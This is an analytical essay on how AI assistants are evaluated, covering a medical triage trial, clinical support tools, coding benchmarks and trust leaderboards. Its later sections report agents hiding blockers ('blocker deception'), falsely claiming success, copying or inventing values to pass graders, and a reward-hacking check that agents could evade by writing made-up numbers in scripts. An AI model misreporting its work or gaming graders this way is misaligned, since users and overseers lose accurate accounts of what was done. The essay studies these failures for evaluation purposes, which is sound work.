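Consistent answers can be outdated. If the government changes a benefit rate, a chatbot that repeats last month's figure is wrong. Evaluators therefore have to check each repeated answer against the facts on the day it was given, and Full Fact's separate criterion for timeliness should help them do this. Because the report uses few questions and focuses on Britain, it is better at finding types of failure than at ranking products.

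An assistant must be consistent to be trustworthy, because users can't safely depend on one whose answer varies with the day or the wording. Someone who gets a wrong answer usually has no reason to ask again the next day. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact wants public trust to rest "on evidence rather than marketing claims", but neither its benchmark nor Google DeepMind's measures users' trust.

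## Medical advice: models that pass exams and the people who consult them

The factual tests described so far grade a model's answers without anyone having to act on them. Correct medical advice does little good if the person reading it misunderstands and stays at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. They preregistered the trial, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and first released the results in 2025.

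### The Oxford trial

The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK, recruited online in late 2024 to resemble the national population. Each read one or two of ten scenarios that described the reader as the patient, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants then chose a level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer about conditions was correct if it named at least one on the list.

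The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

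| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the best level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. The four groups did about equally well at identifying the right level of care, with 43% correct overall, compared with 20% expected from guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

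The result for the level of care is less conclusive than the result for conditions. With 600 answers per group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about eight points or more, so the models may have helped or harmed slightly. Choosing the level of care is arguably the more important decision, since someone who gets to hospital in time doesn't need to know what they have. The condition score favours longer lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so their shorter answers could explain part of the gap between them and the models.

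Despite these results, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answers got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own but only about 69% of the time when talking to users. At most half of the users who saw a relevant condition then included one in their answer. Roughly speaking, information was lost both from users to models and from models to users.

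Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which models' performance fell by 39% on average when they received incomplete instructions over several messages instead of a full description at the start.

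The models made mistakes too. One recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two users described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said the headache came on suddenly. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean says in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Sudden onset is a warning sign, so there was some reason to treat the messages differently, but a doctor who heard the first description would presumably have asked how the headache began.

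Users also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some users may have judged by tone. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

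### Exam questions and physicians' rubrics

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly beat the usual pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

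Noise may account for some of the missing correlation. Only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about brain haemorrhage, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points. But noise can't explain why the exam scores were so much higher. Artificial formats may also make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent failures to recognise urgent cases come from how the test presents them.

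HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to a real consultation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should do or avoid and how many points each item is worth. An AI judge scores the model's reply against the rubric. In an invented example, a rubric for the sudden headache might give 10 points for sending the user to hospital and 4 for explaining why, and deduct 8 for recommending rest at home. A reply that only tells the user to go to hospital would get 10 of the 14 available points, or 71%.

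Rubrics can reward behaviour that multiple-choice questions can't, such as asking about a symptom the user left out. HealthBench also reports how bad a model's worst replies are. At its release, worst-case scores were about a third lower than the average, and models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. The worst-case score is more informative than the average alone because someone with a brain haemorrhage gets only one reply.

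However, HealthBench has no user who must understand the reply and decide what to do. It can give points for a good question, but it can't test whether a worried person would answer it properly. The conversations are also synthetic, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which examines how AI judges and clinicians assess whether medical answers are complete. As its title indicates, the two can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so frequent agreement between them is less reassuring than it seems.

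### Simulated patients

A cheaper way to include the user is to simulate the user with another model, as τ-bench does for customer service. Bean and colleagues tried this by replacing their participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as patients with no medical knowledge. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

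The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about two or three points better. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to real people's scores.

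Part of the explanation is probably that simulated users are too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. As judges, they often gave higher ratings than people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which drew on about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use, also warns that simulation may make chatbots look better than they are. In medicine, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that simulated patients reproduced the clinical content of consultations fairly well but used fewer hesitations and fillers than people trained to play patients.

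Developers can make simulated patients more difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to their messages, which cut the diagnostic accuracy of one medical model, Meditron-70B, from 78.4% to 62.8%, and that of the much smaller BioMistral-7B from 64.2% to 41.8%. This is a better stress test, but lower scores don't necessarily predict results with real people more accurately. Developers could adjust the communication problems until simulated patients scored 34% and still not know which scenarios confuse real people. Human raters thought VeriSim's conversations were of high quality, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* points out that judging conversations one at a time can miss differences between simulated and real users as groups.

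### Assistants that interview the patient

The models in the Oxford trial are now two years old or more, and Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help users or only widen the gap. Further trials are under way. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial in China registered on Veeva, compares DeepSeek with a search engine. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which Tundra Space lists as recruiting, tests whether a more structured interface helps people share their symptoms and interpret the advice.

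There is already good evidence that an assistant can get information from users that they would otherwise leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information through follow-up questions or a minimum number of exchanges.

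The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that participants reported getting from a healthcare provider. Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average for the four interviewing versions than for the user-led version. Versions that asked standard medical questions reached 78%, and those that chose their own questions reached 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by 2026 standards, and the gain came from changing the instructions.

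In SymptomAI, though, Breda and colleagues graded only the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not the user's conclusion. A list of five can contain the right answer and still leave the user unsure which to believe. Clinicians who read the same transcripts made less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they couldn't ask questions of their own. The researchers also relied on participants to report their diagnoses correctly, and only 1,228 reported one.

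*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) describes another Google system, AMIE, which interviewed patients before urgent care appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and supervisors never had to stop a conversation. Patients were highly satisfied and felt more positive about AI afterwards. But the study had only 98 patients, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, and no comparison group.

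A study by Cotte and colleagues comes closer to measuring decisions because it looked at the care people sought as well as the care they intended to seek. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. This is encouraging for dedicated tools, but it may not apply to a general chatbot that relies on the user to volunteer the right details.

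### Helping clinicians

Professionals might make better use of a model's advice than the public does. The best-known evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning but doesn't have to follow it.

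*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer) in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

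A later randomised trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and tracked what happened to them. Reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

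Clinicians also had trouble deciding when to follow the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red warnings, and the experts rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Still, one clinician credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would have missed and that a specialist then confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

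*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, gives another reason to be cautious about reviews of written notes. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. A physician then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. For safety, nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans.

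Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who saw only the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the physician's choices as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones, much like the public in the Oxford trial.

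These results don't contradict the Penda findings, since the staff, tools and clinics were different. But they suggest that some of the improvement reviewers see may be in the notes rather than in the care. A model that reads notes and suggests what is missing will probably make them more complete, and complete notes look like good care to reviewers who never met the patient.

### Testing the user and the assistant together

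A test of how well people and assistants work together needs participants who describe the problem in their own words and then commit to a decision, and a comparison group who use whatever they normally would. Without the comparison group, 43% on the level of care would be hard to interpret. Without the models' separate scores, nobody would know that the models had the relevant knowledge but people didn't benefit from it. Evaluators should save the conversations, because an assistant that fails to ask about symptoms needs a different fix from one that buries the right answer among wrong ones. They should also count separately how often people reject good advice and accept bad advice, which experiments with deliberately wrong answers can examine more directly.

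Scenarios are a reasonable start because they put no one at risk, but people reading about a headache aren't frightened or in pain. When an assistant asks how their neck feels, they can't answer from their own symptoms. Later tests should involve people with real symptoms, under supervision, and those judging the results should have evidence from outside the conversation, such as an examination or a laboratory test.

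Such trials are relatively cheap. The Oxford researchers collected their data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total for the final sample, not counting doctors' time and other costs. A company could afford this for every major release, though perhaps not for every candidate version. Measuring health outcomes is much harder. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

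It would make sense to run decision trials often and outcome trials occasionally, partly to check whether better decisions on scenarios go with better health. Evaluators could use simulated patients between trials, but only for the kinds of problem where the simulated patients have made the same mistakes as real people.

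## Coding agents: passing tests and doing work that developers accept

Software ought to be easier to evaluate than medicine, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Most benchmarks for coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands on their own, rely on this. The best known is SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Its most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that people screened.

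The agent gets a description of a problem and the project's code as it was before somebody fixed it, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The score is the share of tasks on which every test passes.

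Such tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example in which many valid solutions fail because the tests look for a specific function name that a correct solution doesn't need. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes this to the tests' original purpose, since they were written to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5–10% of tasks were flawed. Tests can also be too lenient and pass code that a developer would send back.

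### Would a maintainer merge it?

Maintainers of open-source projects review proposed changes and decide which to merge into the main code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to judge patches as they normally would. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they did not know who or what had written any of the patches.

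The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some rejections must reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates are still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, and the published averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' test-passing patches.

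The adjustment may overstate the agents' performance. It assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, about 47% of the patches that passed the tests would be good, not 55%. On the other hand, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the agents look worse.

Poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, was one common reason for rejection. Other patches broke something else in the project, and some didn't fix the problem even though they had passed the tests. These faults aren't equally serious, since a developer can tidy up clumsy code in a few minutes but may not notice for weeks that a fix doesn't work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on its predecessor mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

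METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch on only 1 of 27 tasks, so in this sample the tests passed bad patches far more often than they failed good ones. This can greatly affect forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but on tasks that take 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers.

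These results do not show that the agents could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults, and the models are at least a year old. The study is stronger evidence about what test scores do not measure than about how good today's agents are.

### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's judgment into the marking

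Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark meant to predict whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that failing one would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so one that meets criteria worth 80% of the total weight scores 0.8.

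Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and an AI model reviews its style. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. On some tasks, the benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.

One task asks the agent to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users see the same result, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. The concern is reasonable, but it is debatable whether the patch deserves the same score as one that doesn't work at all.

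Scores have risen quickly. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the equivalent set in version 1.1, the best of 18 models in LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The versions aren't strictly comparable, because 1.1 gives zero to runs that look up solutions unfairly online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. No patch can score more than 1, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 54.6% of its attempts.

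Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0. On the new version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

FrontierCode is still a proxy, because no maintainer reads the patches it scores. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. A blind review like METR's would be a good check on this claim, ideally with reviewers who didn't write the criteria. The review would be worth repeating as models improve, because model developers now have a reason to train for whatever the criteria reward.

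### Developers who felt faster

Developers can misjudge whether AI helps them, so asking them avoids the problems with automated marking but isn't fully reliable either. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

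The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR now finds it slightly less surprising because maintainers would reject some patches that pass the tests. Benchmark scores don't measure the time developers spend correcting an almost acceptable patch, and developers may not notice how much time this takes.

That trial is now out of date. METR reported a follow-up in February 2026 that pointed towards a speed-up. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks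 that they didn't want to do without AI.

This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. If AI cuts one task from ten hours to two and makes no difference to another, a developer who submits only the second task will appear to gain nothing. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is decent evidence that they value it, but the first trial is a reason not to treat it as proof that they work faster.

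Developers can also use tools they don't trust, since they can check every line of the output. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, yet more distrusted the accuracy of the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). The respondents were volunteers, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### One Astra with a flat score, another with a bad reception

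The scores of OpenAI's two flagship releases of autumn 2026 did not match their reputations. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found more progress on its separate index for coding agents. Astra scored 67, only two points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but used a third as many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

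The praise was much less restrained. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), though he has an interest in saying so. Jozefiak's praise in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026) is more telling, because the blogger's own agent runs on Anthropic's models. Jozefiak thought Astra was a generation ahead at using a computer.

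Some people blamed the index. 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, quotes a Reddit user who wondered how far anyone could trust a benchmark that gave the two models the same score. The index's reliability had practical consequences in South Korea, where the government had used it to help assess models in a national AI programme.

The tie ended after one day, on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a science test that had become too easy, added two tests of office work and doubled the weight of private questions. Astra then stood four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis had been planning a revision for months, so there is no reason to think it was adjusting the score to suit the reviews. But a gap that depends on which tests are included is weak evidence either way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not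 on software engineering* that Epoch AI's own combined index also had Astra four points ahead.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, came second on the Intelligence Index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis found no improvement on the coding agent index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points on that index, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

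Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that reactions to the model had "mostly been negative". Mowshowitz's explanation is that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If that's right, it would be a clear case of Goodhart's law, though the explanation is an impression rather than an experimental result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had "more work ahead" to make the models nice to work with.

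Early testers had complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and a tendency to stop before the work was done. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements. This is plausible for reviews written before the launch, but Mowshowitz wrote ten days after it.

Collected reactions are not a representative sample of users. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a model, and 2% of satisfied users post about it, compared with 10% of dissatisfied users. Then 56% of the posts will be negative. People who post about a new model in its first week also tend to use AI heavily, often for programming. A random sample of subscribers, or figures on how many switched back to the old model, would be much better evidence. OpenAI says many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol by default, but they are not typical customers.

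The mix of tasks may explain part of the mismatch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was "bad at software engineering". A model like that could have a high average score and still give programmers good reason to complain.

### Work that looks finished

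OpenAI's own tests support one complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

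An omission of this kind can do more harm than a failure the agent reports. If an agent can't find the sales figures for March and builds the annual report from the other eleven months without saying so, the user may send the incomplete report to the board. A warning would have let the user supply the missing figures. Benchmarks that grade only the finished product give no credit for such a warning in the agent's closing message. GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent on easy questions, but its tendency to guess on AA-Omniscience suggests that it, too, tends not to disclose gaps.

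Epoch AI has tried grading agents by the standard it applies to its own staff. The tasks come from its regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and require a model to gather context for itself. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. One small research organisation doesn't represent the whole economy. A draft that is two-thirds right can also save a worker time, although somebody still has to find the third that is wrong.

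### Checking a pass after the event

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, propose four checks on passes that a benchmark has already recorded. They keep the original score and report beside it whether the pass withstands these checks.

| Check | What the evaluator does | When a pass fails |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Runs the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output | The grader doesn't confirm the pass |
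| Reward hacking | Traces each value in the answer to the agent's commands, its inputs or text it typed | The agent copied or made up a value that it should have worked out |
| Deception | Compares the agent's final message with the repeated grading | The agent made a false claim about a concrete fault |
| Reliability | Runs the task five times | The results don't all fall in the same band: pass, partial or fail |

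An AI judge helps with the middle two checks, but its verdict can count against a run only if at least two of its three votes agree.

The researchers applied all four checks to 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with five models. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (23%) met all four. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, 76 of 180 did (42%). Most rejections came from the competence and reliability checks, which don't need the judge for their final verdicts. Together they accounted for 77% of rejections on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench.

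Despite these figures, the other passes may still have been genuine. The most common problem on Terminal-Bench was reliability, with 68 passes failing because at least one of the five runs had a different result. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time, and passed the recorded run, has a 34% chance of failing at least one of the other four. It could still suit someone who can check the work and try again.

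Runs recorded as passes also tended to score lower when repeated, and runs recorded as failures tended to score higher. Sediqin and colleagues say that aggregate scores hide this. But chance would produce the same pattern, just as the luckiest of 27 leaderboard entries is likely to score lower when retested. On Agents' Last Exam, the average change across all tasks was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the benchmark's overall scores seem about right even though many individual passes are not dependable.

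The checks can change how models compare. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Recorded passes | Passes that failed the reliability check | Passes that survived all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 | 2 |

Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 shrinks from nine passes to one. The samples are too small to rank the models reliably, but they suggest that a buyer who needs dependable results could reasonably choose differently from a buyer who looks only at the score.

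When the agents failed, they often falsely reported success. Across 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the deception check confirmed the fewest false claims for Opus 5 (17) and the most for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (55). About half of Sonnet's were milder overstatements. The check does not establish whether an agent knew its report was false.

The reward-hacking check has a similar limit, because it looks for a visible trace of work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed it on 49 of the 97 tasks. The researchers reviewed all of those verdicts by hand and agreed with them, but a model that did a calculation correctly in its private reasoning might also leave no trace.

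The check is also easy to evade. Sediqin and colleagues planted the correct answer in runs that had been clean. The check caught 36 of 38 cases where the value appeared in the output, but only 2 of 45 where the agent's own code wrote it. A developer who trained an agent to pass this check might therefore just teach it to put made-up numbers in a script.

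## Do people trust the assistants that deserve it?

Repeating an agent's tasks and checking its claims can show whether it deserves trust, but users seldom see such results and mostly form an opinion by talking to the assistant. HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, collects these opinions. Prolific recruits research participants, so it can choose who votes, whereas Arena has to take whoever visits.

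*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the first 23,404 participants and 28 models. The researchers recruited people in the UK and the US from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they picked the better model, or a tie, on five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, "trust, ethics and safety", and the overall winner.

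Prolific defines trust as the perceived reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety of what a model says and does. The trust question covers all four, so someone who finds one model more reliable and the other safer has no obvious way to answer it.

### The statistics behind the ranking

HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties. If *η* is model A's advantage over model B, then

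P(A wins) = e^*η*/*Z*, P(tie) = *ν*/*Z*, P(B wins) = e^(−*η*)/*Z*,

where *Z* = e^*η* + e^(−*η*) + *ν*, and *ν* describes how often people choose a tie on that question. The advantage *η* is the difference between the models' general ratings, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then weight these adjustments by census figures, so that the ranking reflects the adult population and not the mix of people they happened to recruit.

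Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over. A site that attracts mostly young enthusiasts could easily put a different model first than the overall ranking does.

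Participants chose a tie 65% of the time on trust but only 10% of the time on the overall winner, which makes trust much harder to measure. If people who pick a side prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, a hundred comparisons would give A about 54 overall wins to B's 36, but only about 21 to 14 on trust. An evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to measure the lead on trust as precisely as the overall lead.

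Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations give people too little to judge by. The second explanation seems likely to explain much of the finding. A chat about sport or a recipe rarely tests a model's ethics, and people who don't know the answer to their own question can't easily tell which of two plausible replies is more reliable.

### What rose from 16% to 69%

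A few weeks after Google released Gemini 3, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's trust score had "surged from 16% to 69%" on HUMAINE. According to the article, the model ranked first on trust, ethics and safety 69% of the time across demographic groups, compared with 16% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is therefore not the percentage of users who trusted the model.

The figure is probably what Petrova and colleagues call P(best). Their statistical method generates many sets of ratings consistent with the votes, and P(best) is the share of these sets in which a model comes first. P(best) can change a great deal when opinions barely move. If only two models were in contention, going from one standard error behind the rival to half a standard error ahead would raise a model's P(best) from 16% to 69%. A model with a tiny but real lead will also approach 100% as votes accumulate,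 even if nobody's opinion of it changes.

The article also says that people had become five times more likely to choose the model in head-to-head comparisons. That can't be literally true if the baseline is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the original ranking and so must already have won around half its comparisons or more. Gemini 3 Pro was probably the most trusted model on the list at the time, but by an unknown margin. Google's reputation doesn't explain the result, since participants didn't know which models they were using.

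*GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reported results for three new OpenAI models in July 2026, by which time the leaderboard had grown to 54 models. Google's models held the top three places. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so well on the technical benchmarks, ranked 38th overall and 34th on trust, while Terra, from the same family, ranked 27th and 19th. Bhatia warns against making much of the trust ranks, since most match-ups on that question were close to a coin flip.

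Prolific also had an AI judge analyse the conversations. It rated all three models among the top five for how trustworthy their assertions were, and Terra as the best calibrated of all 54. The three were also the least flattering models Prolific had measured. Bhatia concludes that avoiding flattery didn't hurt their standing with participants, who objected to their brevity and lack of warmth. This may be right, but all three models were brief, cool and unflattering, so the votes can't separate the effects of these qualities. We also don't know whether the judge or the participants were better at identifying which models deserved trust, because neither had a record of which answers were correct.

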